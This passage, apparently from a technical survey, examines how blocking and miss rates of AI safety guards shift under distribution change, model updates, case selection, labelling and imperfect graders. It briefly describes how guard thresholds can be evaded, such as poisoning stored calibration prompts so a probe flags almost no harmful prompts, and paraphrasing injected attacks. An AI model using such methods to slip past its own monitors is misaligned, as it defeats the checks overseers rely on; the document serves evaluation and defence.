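Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured how much protection groups give when the mix changes. They studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions and abstain when they are too uncertain, with a limit of 10% on the share of wrong answers among those given. The questions came from ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions,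 then tested on a mix that was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. Over 500 random splits, the error rate exceeded the limit this often:

| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The shift does not explain all of the 47%, because the single threshold for Qwen exceeded the limit in 11% of splits even without a shift. Defining difficulty by the same uncertainty score that the thresholds used also favoured separate thresholds. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by another model's scores, the single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of splits, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

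The full version of their method adds fallback thresholds for small groups and a correction for testing several groups at once. On data without a shift, it reduced the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

### A gate that grants requests it must never grant

An access-control system determines, for example, whether an employee may open a file. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, studied systems in which a learned model scores each request and a conformal gate grants it if the score is high enough. They calibrated the gate only on requests that the policy refuses, so its guarantee is class-conditional. A wrongly granted request corresponds to a miss.

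One experiment used a policy of 15 rules and ran 20 repetitions, each with about 2,908 test requests that the gate should refuse. About 2,781 of these, or 96%, were on a hard-deny list of requests that the system must never grant. With a limit of 5%, the gate granted 4.72% of the requests it should have refused and 4.58% of those on the hard-deny list, or about 127 hard-deny requests per repetition. Tightening the limit to 0.5% reduced the hard-deny rate to 0.37%, which is still about 10 requests per repetition.

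The 4.58% miss rate on the hard-deny list does not contradict the guarantee, which limits the average miss rate over all requests that the policy refuses to at most 5%. It does not require a rate of zero on any subset of them, even the requests that matter most. The α/*p* bound for the hard-deny list is 5%/0.96, or about 5.2%, so 4.58% is within it.

The policy was artificial, so these percentages are not evidence about real systems. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also tested a gate with a 1% limit on two policies based on real organisations, where the hard-deny lists covered 4.2% and 15.7% of possible requests. The gate granted about 0.2% of the listed requests under each policy. Under the α/*p* bound, these rates could have been as high as about 24% and 6%, so the errors were far from concentrated on the lists. The gate kept the rates low partly by refusing 70% of legitimate requests under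 one policy and 22% under the other.

A fixed rule that refuses everything on the list can bring the rate there to zero if it identifies each request correctly. But it is easy to write a list that is too broad. One author and three language models each translated the policies' explicit restrictions into list entries. Between 50% and 70% of each writer's entries also covered requests that the policy grants, usually because a rule elsewhere in the policy allowed them. Without review, the lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant.

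### Changed prompts and datasets

If deployment no longer resembles the source of the calibration cases, the proof does not apply, but the threshold may still work. Salem and colleagues tested this by changing only the wording of the prompt. They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a default template, again using a limit of 10%, then applied it to the same kind of science questions under two other templates, one with formal academic phrasing and one with an instruction to reason step by step.

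| Template | Error rate, old threshold | Share answered | Error rate, new threshold | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Under the formal template, the threshold still kept the error rate under the limit because the model's uncertainty scores hardly changed. Under the reasoning template, the model spread its probability over more options, and its scores rose, so it answered fewer questions. Its error rate still nearly tripled, so a low score was probably weaker evidence of a correct answer than before. Recalibrating on questions with the reasoning template brought the error rate back under the limit, but the model then answered barely a third of the questions. Salem and colleagues estimate that recalibration takes a few hundred labelled examples.

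A threshold can also become too strict. One calibrated for Llama on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, let the model answer only 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with about 70% for a threshold calibrated on ARC. The corresponding MMLU-Pro thresholds for Qwen and Gemma allowed no answers. A guard calibrated on a challenge set that is harder than real traffic may be overcautious in the same way. Recalibrating Llama with 25 labelled ARC questions did not help, because certifying a 10% error limit with 95% confidence takes at least 29 answers without an error. The model could answer 27.7% of the questions after recalibration with 50 labelled questions, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500.

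*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) moved thresholds between datasets that differed more. The models extracted names from text or answered factual questions, and a threshold on a confidence score determined which outputs to release. Kotte calibrated on news articles and tested on social media posts and Wikipedia text, then calibrated on trivia questions and tested on real Google queries. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released outputs. The error rate exceeded this target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the system released almost nothing.

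The target was hard to meet mostly because the tasks were hard. Without a threshold, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases. For a model with overall error rate μ, even a perfect score, which withholds only wrong outputs, would have to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs to meet a target error rate of α. With α at 10%, that is a third of outputs when μ is 40% and 82% when μ is 84%. Error rates on the original datasets were mostly well above 10% too. The 14 failures are therefore weak evidence about how a moderate shift affects a guard that comfortably met its limit before.

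Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each observed error, and it failed in 14 of 16 runs at every step size tested. A monitor that was given the correct answer for every output, including the withheld ones, met the target in all 16. On easier data it released 65% to 97% of outputs. Kotte proves that if the shift can take any form, a system that gets feedback only on the outputs it releases cannot guarantee the target. Developers who want such a guarantee would therefore have to label withheld cases too.

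### New tools and attacks

The tool-call guard of Rahman and colleagues gave the most favourable results. With its thresholds unchanged, it stayed within its limits under all eight shifted conditions, which included new language models, new attacks and tool suites absent from calibration. Simplified versions of two earlier defences, PACT and FIDES, complied 61% and 48% of the time on average. Rahman and colleagues call these results empirical compliance and reserve "certificate" for cases exchangeable with the calibration set or for recalibrated guards.

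Two features probably helped the thresholds hold. A new tool still has fields for recipients and accounts, so a threshold for their role already exists. The violation rate also had room to rise, since in the experiment without a shift it was at most 0.3% in target fields, against a limit of 1%. That margin came with the low utility reported above.

Attacks are harder to detect when the attacker's exact text does not appear in the field. Rahman and colleagues use one score that measures the overlap between a field and the attacker's goal. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate field, was 0.93. This figure is inflated because the score is computed from the same text that defines a violation. For a stress test without verbatim attack text, they used another score, which compares clean and attacked runs and had an AUC of 0.76. A guard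 that is worse at separating violations from legitimate fields must block more legitimate fields to meet the same limit. A guarantee for a threshold calibrated on verbatim attacks also does not extend to paraphrased ones.

### Guards left unchanged after a model update

A threshold can fail even when the requests stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which read a model's internal activations. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probe or its threshold.

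In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-block rate at least doubled in ten, fell by half or more in one, and stayed within a factor of two in seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the tests where the threshold failed. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts, and therefore the AUC, stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. A developer who checks only the ranking would miss the increase in false blocks.

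The thresholds held when the average and spread of harmless prompts' scores stayed roughly the same. Those two quantities accounted for the change in the false-block rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning a model for safety changed the rate more than a similar amount of general fine-tuning. The thresholds failed in eight of nine tests in the first phase of the study and in three of nine in the second. The phases used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so the cause of that difference is unclear.

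To restore the false-block rate without new labels, Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. In all nine tests of the first phase, this brought the rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. If the stored prompts were a random sample of harmless deployment traffic, developers could use the rank argument to prove a limit on the new false-block rate. They would still need labelled harmful prompts to check the miss rate.

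The repair also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with the highest-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rose so high that the probe flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

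## How the choice of cases changes the blocking rate

Choosing different test cases can change the blocking rate a great deal, even when the guard, its threshold and the underlying model stay the same. The choice can make the guard look better or worse than it is in deployment.

### The difficulty mix

Suppose a guard misses 1% of blatant harmful requests and 40% of subtle ones. On a test set that is 90% blatant and 10% subtle, its miss rate is

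0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

On a set that is 30% blatant and 70% subtle, it is

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 40% = 28.3%.

The same guard blocks 95.1% of requests when 10% of them are subtle, and 71.7% when 70% are. Its miss rate rises by 3.9 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of subtle requests, from 1% when none are subtle to 40% when all are.

The choice of cases can therefore raise or lower the measured rate. If half of the harmful requests in deployment are subtle, the guard's true miss rate is 20.5%. Testers who copy explicit requests from a published list might end up with the first set and report 4.9%, while red-teamers who look for clever disguises might end up with the second and report 28.3%. A challenge set overstates the miss rate only if the requests that the guard tends to miss make up a larger share of the set than of harmful requests in deployment.

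The mix can also determine which of two guards looks better. Suppose a second guard misses 6% of blatant requests and 20% of subtle ones. It does worse than the original guard on the first set, missing 7.4% of requests against 4.9%, but much better on the second, missing 15.8% against 28.3%. The two guards tie when 20% of the requests are subtle.

Published results often give readers too little information to judge the mix of cases. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them, the main or only result was the share of cases that passed or failed, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The review also found that 170 benchmarks test only kinds of risk their designers defined in advance, using fixed triggers such as a standard list of jailbreak prompts, and another 33 search for new examples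 of known risks. Most of these benchmarks therefore include no cases of a kind of attack that nobody anticipated, however common it is in deployment.

### Three test sets from one pool of photographs

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a selection rule can matter even when every label is correct. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for it by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and showed each one to at least ten paid workers, who marked whether it contained the object in question. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it as containing the object.

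Recht and colleagues then drew three test sets from the same pool, removed mislabelled photographs by hand, and ran the same classifiers on each.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
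| Highest selection frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The results span about 14 points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding the oldest design. Chance cannot explain this spread, because a test of 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of at most about one point.

However, classifiers that did better on the original test almost always did better on the new ones too. In this case, the selection rule made the absolute scores unreliable, but the comparison between models still held.

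### Severe cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers have studied the effect of case selection for longer, and they call it spectrum bias when the patients in a study differ from those who will take the test in practice. The standard example is a study that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers. Severe disease is easier to detect, and healthy people cause fewer false alarms than patients who have a different illness with similar symptoms. A similar test of a guard would pair blatant requests for weapons with harmless questions about cooking. The blatant requests would raise the blocking rate, and the cooking questions would lower the false-block rate.

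Reviewers often combine the two rates into a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a test flags a sick person divided by the odds that it flags a healthy one. For a guard that blocks 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the ratio is 81. To measure the effect of a flaw in study design, reviewers divide the ratio in studies with the flaw by the ratio in studies without it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a result above one means the flawed studies overestimate accuracy.

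The main estimates come from two reviews, by Lijmer and colleagues (1999) and Rutjes and colleagues (2006). Lijmer and colleagues examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Studies that recruited sick patients and a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of ordinary clinical patients. If the guard's odds ratio of 81 were overestimated by the same factor, its true ratio would be 27. If its false-block rate stayed at 10%, its blocking rate would then be 75% instead of 90%.

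Rutjes and colleagues analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which the earlier review had used. For the only five studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, they found an even larger factor of 4.9, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the data were also compatible with no effect. The overestimate was large for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

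Rutjes and colleagues had firmer results for subtler forms of selection. Odds ratios were about 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enrol patients consecutively, and about 1.6 times as high in studies that collected their data retrospectively. But they were half as high in studies that selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test. The researchers suggest that doctors may not refer patients whose diagnosis is already fairly clear, which would leave the harder cases for the test.

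Accuracy is usually higher in studies with healthy controls, but not always. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of AI systems that look for dying bone tissue in hip images. In eight studies with healthy controls, the systems detected 89% of cases and correctly cleared 93% of controls. In four studies whose controls had other diseases, they detected 95% and cleared 96%. The choice of controls cannot directly explain the difference in detection, because the detection rate depends only on the patients with osteonecrosis. The two groups of studies probably differed in other ways.

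*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that excluding four studies with separate control groups changed overall accuracy little. But the five remaining studies put the detection rate anywhere between 59% and 92%, so they could not rule out a substantial effect. Medical evidence therefore supports a general suspicion of clear-cut cases but doesn't provide a correction factor that developers could apply to a guard.

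### Prompts that failed before

Developers often build test sets from past failures. One example is OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which Williams and colleagues used as a baseline. Such a set will contain prompts that the model often fails on, but also some that it happened to fail on once.

Suppose a model fails half the time on 100 prompts and 1% of the time on another 900. Testers run each prompt once and keep the ones that fail. They can expect to keep about 50 from the first group and 9 from the second, or 59 in all. Because they kept only failures, the model's recorded failure rate on these 59 prompts is 100%. When they run the same unchanged model again, it fails on about 25 of the 50 and almost none of the 9, which is about 43% of the set. A developer who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the model had improved a lot.

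Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A result selected because it was extreme will usually be less extreme the next time. Stricter selection does not solve the problem. If the testers ran every prompt three times and kept only those on which the model failed all three, they would collect 12 or 13 prompts, almost all from the first group. The model would still fail on only half of them in the next run.

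For a fair comparison, developers need new runs of both versions. If an update halved the failure rate on every prompt, the new version would fail on about 21% of the 59 prompts, and the developer should compare that with the old version's 43%, not with 100%. These percentages don't estimate the overall failure rate, which is 5.9% for the old version on the full set of 1,000 prompts.

Regression to the mean also explains much of the drop in the ImageNet experiment. Average accuracy fell by almost 12 points on the first of the three new test sets, even though its photographs matched the original's in selection frequency and so should have been about equally easy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of this drop to noise in the workers' judgements.

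Ten workers can give only a rough estimate of a photograph's selection frequency. The Flickr pool probably contained many unclear photographs, so if 75% of the workers marked one, that estimate was likely to be too high. ImageNet's photographs had already been selected for quality, so the same estimate was more likely to be too low for them. Matching photographs by estimated frequency therefore paired ImageNet photographs with slightly worse ones from Flickr.

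Engstrom and colleagues compare this to two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will also land heads every time. Its results will be identical to a rigged coin's, so only new flips can reveal the difference.

Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new judgements, from 40 workers per photograph. In the first experiment, the new test set's average selection frequency had been 2 points above the original's. In the new data it was 4.5 points below, at 80.7% against 85.2%. They then estimated how accurate the classifiers would have been if the two sets had truly matched. Using the new selection frequencies directly reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Two methods that also correct for the noise remaining in 40 judgements reduced it to 4.6 and 3.6 points.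 The size of the reduction depends on the statistical model, but by all three estimates at least half of the drop came from the way the photographs were selected.

### The model that selected the cases

When a test set consists of one model's past failures, another model's result on it depends heavily on how far the two models' weaknesses overlap. Call the model in the example of 1,000 prompts model A, and suppose that model B also fails half the time on 100 prompts and 1% of the time on the rest. Both models fail on 5.9% of the full set. If B's 100 weak prompts are different from A's, B would fail on about one of the 59 prompts that A failed, or 2%, while A would fail on 43% of them in new runs. B would look far safer, although it is exactly as reliable. If B's weak prompts were the same as A's, it would also fail 43% of the time.

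In the extreme case, a guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text has a blocking rate of 0% on a set of its own misses, however often the testers repeat the run. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues more generally that anyone can build a test on which a given model scores zero, as long as the model makes any errors. Models that closely resemble that model will also score badly, regardless of their ability. The paper concludes that absolute scores on such sets are meaningless as measures of what a model can do. It treats whether the sets can rank models as a largely separate question.

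*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined the rankings of 18 language models of the time. Phang, Chen and colleagues used a filter called AFLite to remove the easy questions from four public tests.

1. One of the 18 models, known as the adversary, turns every question into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers learn to answer questions from these numbers, each using a different random part of the training data.
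3. The filter removes every test question that a large enough share of the classifiers answers correctly.
4. The process repeats with the remaining data until a round removes few further training questions.

Phang and colleagues then gave the surviving questions to separately trained versions of all 18 models. One of the tests, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%.

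The ranking of the models changed with the adversary used to filter the questions. Some of this was probably noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places. But noise would not explain why models built from the same pretrained model as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose. Only the weakest of them did not fall, because they had no room to. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the apparent difficulty may have come from the labels.

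A similar pattern appeared in questions written by people. To build the ANLI dataset, crowdworkers tried to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. A version of RoBERTa-Large that Phang and colleagues trained separately scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this part of the study because few such datasets existed.

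The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards, so the effects may now differ in size, but the mechanism is still relevant to red-teaming. If testers rewrite each prompt until it gets past their own guard, a competitor's guard will tend to look better on the resulting set even if it is no better in general. Rankings were probably preserved in the ImageNet experiment because human workers, rather than one of the competing models, determined which photographs to include.

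### Cases that a detector had to flag

Reviewers cannot read all of a system's logs, so they may read only the messages a detector flagged and keep the ones they judge harmful. The test set then omits the harmful messages that the detector missed.

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 170:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 |
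| Harmless | 90 | 810 |

If the detector blocks whatever it flags, its true blocking rate is 80% and its false-block rate is 10%. But reviewers who read only the flagged messages will calculate 100% for both rates, because the detector blocked all 80 harmful messages and all 90 harmless messages they read.

The test set also gives misleading blocking rates for other guards. Suppose a guard similar to the detector blocks 78 of the 80 harmful messages that the detector flagged and 6 of the 20 that it missed. Its blocking rate is 97.5% on the test set but 84% on all harmful messages. A guard with a different design blocks 70 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, so its rate is 87.5% on the test set and 88% overall. The second guard scores ten points lower on the test set even though it blocks more harmful messages overall.

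Doctors know this problem as verification bias. They confirm a disease with a reference test such as a biopsy, which they are less likely to order after a negative result on the first test. In the example, if reviewers read all the flagged messages and one in ten of the others, they will find 80 harmful messages that the detector flagged and about 2 that it missed, so the blocking rate will appear to be 98%. They will also find 90 harmless messages that it flagged and about 81 that it did not, so the false-block rate will appear to be 53%.

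The diagnostic odds ratio does not reveal the distortion, because the errors in the two rates cancel out and the ratio is 36 for both the full data and the partly reviewed data. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a bias with opposite effects on the two rates can leave the ratio almost unchanged. That may be why neither Lijmer and colleagues nor Rutjes and colleagues could show a consistent effect of partial verification. Their null results are therefore weak evidence that partial verification does not distort a blocking rate.

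The medical reviews did find signs of a related problem, which arises when researchers use one reference test for patients with positive results and another for those with negative results. Lijmer and colleagues estimated that this raises the odds ratio by a factor of 2.2. Rutjes and colleagues found a factor of about 1.6, though it was not statistically significant. Developers would create the same problem if they had people judge the flagged messages but used automatic labels for the rest, perhaps from a model that misses the same kinds of messages as the one being tested.

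Reviewers can correct the blocking rate if they read a random sample of the unflagged messages. If they read one in ten, they can count each of the 2 missed messages ten times, which gives an estimated 20 misses and a blocking rate of 80%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on two messages, but reviewers can't make the correction at all if they read none of the unflagged messages.

### Many prompts from a few templates

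The earlier example of 100 ideas with four versions each assumed that the guard gives every version of an idea the same verdict. Testers can also calculate how much information they lose when the verdicts only partly agree. For example, a test set might contain 400 prompts made from 40 templates, each with 10 variants that differ in topic, names or wording.

The within-template correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly the results agree. It is 0 if the results within a template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if all the variants of a template always get the same result. With *n* prompts in total and *m* variants per template, the effective sample size is

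*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from adding up variances. If *m* results are independent, the variance of their total is *m* times the variance of a single result. If every two results have correlation ρ, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ times the variance of a single result. The variance of the total is then larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If a set of 400 prompts contains 10 variants of each case, and results on variants of the same case have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the measured blocking rate is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, times what it would be for 400 independent prompts. The set therefore carries about as much information as 400/5.5, or 73, independent cases. If the guard misses 10% of the prompts, a standard 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points instead of 3.

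Adding variants hardly helps. With 100 variants per template, the set would grow to 4,000 prompts, but the effective sample size would rise only from 73 to 79. With 40 templates, it can't exceed 80 however many variants the testers write. Spreading the original 400 prompts over 80 templates with 5 variants each would raise the effective sample size to 133.

In these calculations, every template has the same number of variants. Unequal numbers can change the blocking rate itself. Suppose the guard blocks every variant of 36 templates and misses every variant of the other 4. With 10 variants of each template, the miss rate is 10%. But if red-teamers follow up their successes by writing 37 variants of each template that gets past the guard and only 7 of each of the others, the miss rate rises to 37%, although the set still has 400 prompts from the same 40 templates.

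## How labels, graders and counting rules change the blocking rate

After testers choose their cases, someone has to decide which ones are harmful and what counts as a block. These decisions can change the blocking rate by many percentage points even when the cases, the guard and its threshold stay the same.

### How a case gets its label

Annotators work from a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether guards respect permissions, three annotators with security experience each labelled 200 situations as lawful or forbidden. They worked separately and saw the same policy, request and evidence as the models. All three agreed on 186 situations. They settled the other 14 by discussion, which reversed the original majority label in 3 of them.

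The policy also has to define where harm begins. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a dataset for guards that check images as well as text, uses four labels: allow, warn, review and refuse. Its two annotators chose the same label for 23,787 of 27,819 items, or 85.5%. Of the items they agreed on, 3,213 were labeled "refuse" and 8,443 were labeled "warn", "review" or "refuse". A tester who needs only two classes could reasonably treat either group as the harmful items, but the larger group would contain many more borderline ones.

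When two annotators disagree, someone else has to decide. *Guarding with Judgment* sent all 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 items on which the annotators agreed but a model's assessment differed. Three annotators always produce a majority when there are two labels, but they can split three ways when there are more. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, dropped 8 items and kept 243. Its annotators were unanimous on 165 of those, split two to one on 67, and split three ways on 11. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, removed 21 of 1,500 questions because a senior researcher found that they did not address the intended risk.

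Annotators tend to agree more on whether something is harmful than on why. In *AURA-Eval*, they were unanimous on 70 of the 84 items that asked only whether an action was safe. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs of AI agents. Their labels for the resulting harm matched the final labels in 80% to 88% of runs, but their labels for how the agent had failed matched in only 60% to 72%.

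Different annotators would also have produced different labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had language models label BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the samples. The paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if a new group of people relabelled the data. This estimate extrapolates from models to people, though earlier work found that people disagree more than models on such tasks.

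Annotators will agree on blatant requests under almost any policy, so high agreement does not always mean that the policy is clear or the annotators are careful.

### Keeping only unanimous cases

Testers may keep only the cases on which every annotator agreed, because those labels are the most trustworthy. This rule can remove many of a guard's misses from the test set, since the requests that annotators disagree on are often also hard for the guard to classify.

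The earlier example of a guard that misses 1% of blatant harmful requests and 40% of subtle ones shows the size of the effect. Take 500 requests of each kind, and let each annotator independently recognise a blatant request as harmful 98% of the time and a subtle one 70% of the time. The expected results are:

| Rule for keeping a harmful request | Blatant requests kept | Subtle requests kept | Guard's miss rate |
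|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 500 | 500 | 20.5% |
| At least two of three annotators call it harmful | 499 | 392 | 18.2% |
| All three annotators call it harmful | 471 | 172 | 11.4% |
| All five annotators call it harmful | 452 | 84 | 7.1% |

Under a unanimity rule, adding annotators makes the test easier. Going from no filter to five unanimous annotators cuts the measured miss rate by nearly two-thirds, even though the guard is unchanged. This calculation assumes that the guard misses subtle requests equally often whether the annotators all recognised them or disagreed about them. If it misses the disputed ones more often, the measured miss rate falls further.

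*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, November 2026) tested AI systems that analyze videos of gallbladder removals and measured how their errors cluster on disputed cases. Before the surgeon places the first clip, the system should confirm that the anatomy is exposed clearly enough, because cutting the wrong duct can cause lasting harm. Confirming an insufficient view is equivalent to a miss. Three experts from a pool of twenty rated each video on three criteria, and the majority rating on each criterion decided whether the view was sufficient. An insufficient video was disputed if one of the three experts had judged it sufficient.

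The standard rule set its threshold by conformal calibration, with a 10% limit on false confirmations. A second rule, which Xiang and colleagues call certified confirmation, used a stricter threshold. The test had 238 insufficient videos, and the two rules falsely confirmed these numbers of them:

| | Standard rule | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
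| Clear videos | 17 of 199 (8.5%) | 5 of 199 (2.5%) |
| All insufficient videos | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |

The standard rule's overall error rate was close to its limit, but its error rate on disputed videos was twice as high. If the researchers had kept only the clear videos, they would have measured an error rate of 8.5% and seen no problem.

Errors gather on disputed videos because a good system gives higher scores to videos that more experts would accept. A video that one expert in three accepted is likely to score closer to the threshold than one that all three rejected. Xiang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of how panels vote, that the rule that confirms the most sufficient videos at a given average error rate also falsely confirms the most disputed ones, so better recognition alone would not stop errors from gathering there.

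The certified rule uses the Learn-then-Test method to choose one threshold that meets the 10% limit for disputed videos as well as overall, with 90% confidence. Disputed videos have to be identified only during calibration, which is essential in practice because nobody in the operating theatre knows how a panel would vote. This protection reduced the share of sufficient videos that the system confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

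The results are imprecise because there were only 39 disputed videos. The 95% interval for the standard rule's 20.5% runs from 9% to 37%. The upper bound for the certified rule is 15.3%, so the test did not establish that its true rate is below 10%. Disputed videos were also less common in the test than in the calibration data, so the conditions for the formal guarantee did not strictly hold.

### Wrong labels

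Suppose 10% of the cases labelled harmful are actually harmless. A guard that blocks 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones will score

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 5% = 88.7%.

The guard's apparent miss rate is 11.3%, more than five times its true rate of 2%. Even a perfect guard would score only 90% on this set. An overcautious guard with the same 98% blocking rate and a false-block rate of 30% would score 91.2%, because blocking the mislabelled cases counts in its favour. Developers who tuned a guard to improve this score could make the guard worse.

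Nearly 10% of the labels in a published test could plausibly be wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models' answers on MMStar, a 1,500-question test of image understanding. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the official answer. These are only candidates for correction, since models can share a mistake.

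Testers often look for wrong labels by rechecking the cases a model appeared to get wrong. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) did this for two models that sorted arguments into categories. The annotators were wrong in 10 of o3-mini's 35 apparent errors and 13 of GPT-4o's 31. But the study warns against raising the models' scores on this basis, because nobody had rechecked the cases where model and annotators agreed, and both could have been wrong.

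For a guard, those unchecked cases include harmful requests that the annotators labelled harmless and the guard allowed. If a guard blocks 392 of the 400 harmful requests that the annotators recognised, its measured blocking rate is 98%. If the set also contains 20 harmful requests that both missed, rechecking only the disagreements won't find them, and the true rate is 392/420, or 93.3%.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

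When the test concerns a model's outputs, a grader has to decide whether each output is a failure. The grader is often another language model. It will miss some failures and flag some acceptable outputs.

Two numbers describe these errors. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Testers estimate both by comparing the grader's verdicts with human labels on a sample. If θ is the true failure rate, the observed rate *p* is

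*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts real failures that the grader flags, and the second counts false flags. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating prevalence:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of outputs as failures, the corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. Of 10,000 outputs, roughly 128 are real failures. The grader flags 103 of them, along with 197 of the 9,872 acceptable outputs, so nearly two-thirds of its 300 flags are wrong.

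Safety graders can be much less specific than this. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, checked 500 of its grader's verdicts against human judgements. The grader missed only 3 of 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, for a specificity of 86%. At that rate, a model that never failed would appear to fail about 14% of the time.

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. In the example of 300 flags, a specificity of 0.99 instead of 0.98 would give a failure rate of 2.5%, while 0.97 would give zero. If testers had estimated the 0.98 from 500 acceptable outputs, 10 of which the grader flagged, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate would run from about 1% to 3.7%, so the data would be compatible with any failure rate from zero to about 2.6%.

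With fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their permitted scope, reports uncorrected rates as its main result and uses corrected rates only to show how much grader error could affect the results.

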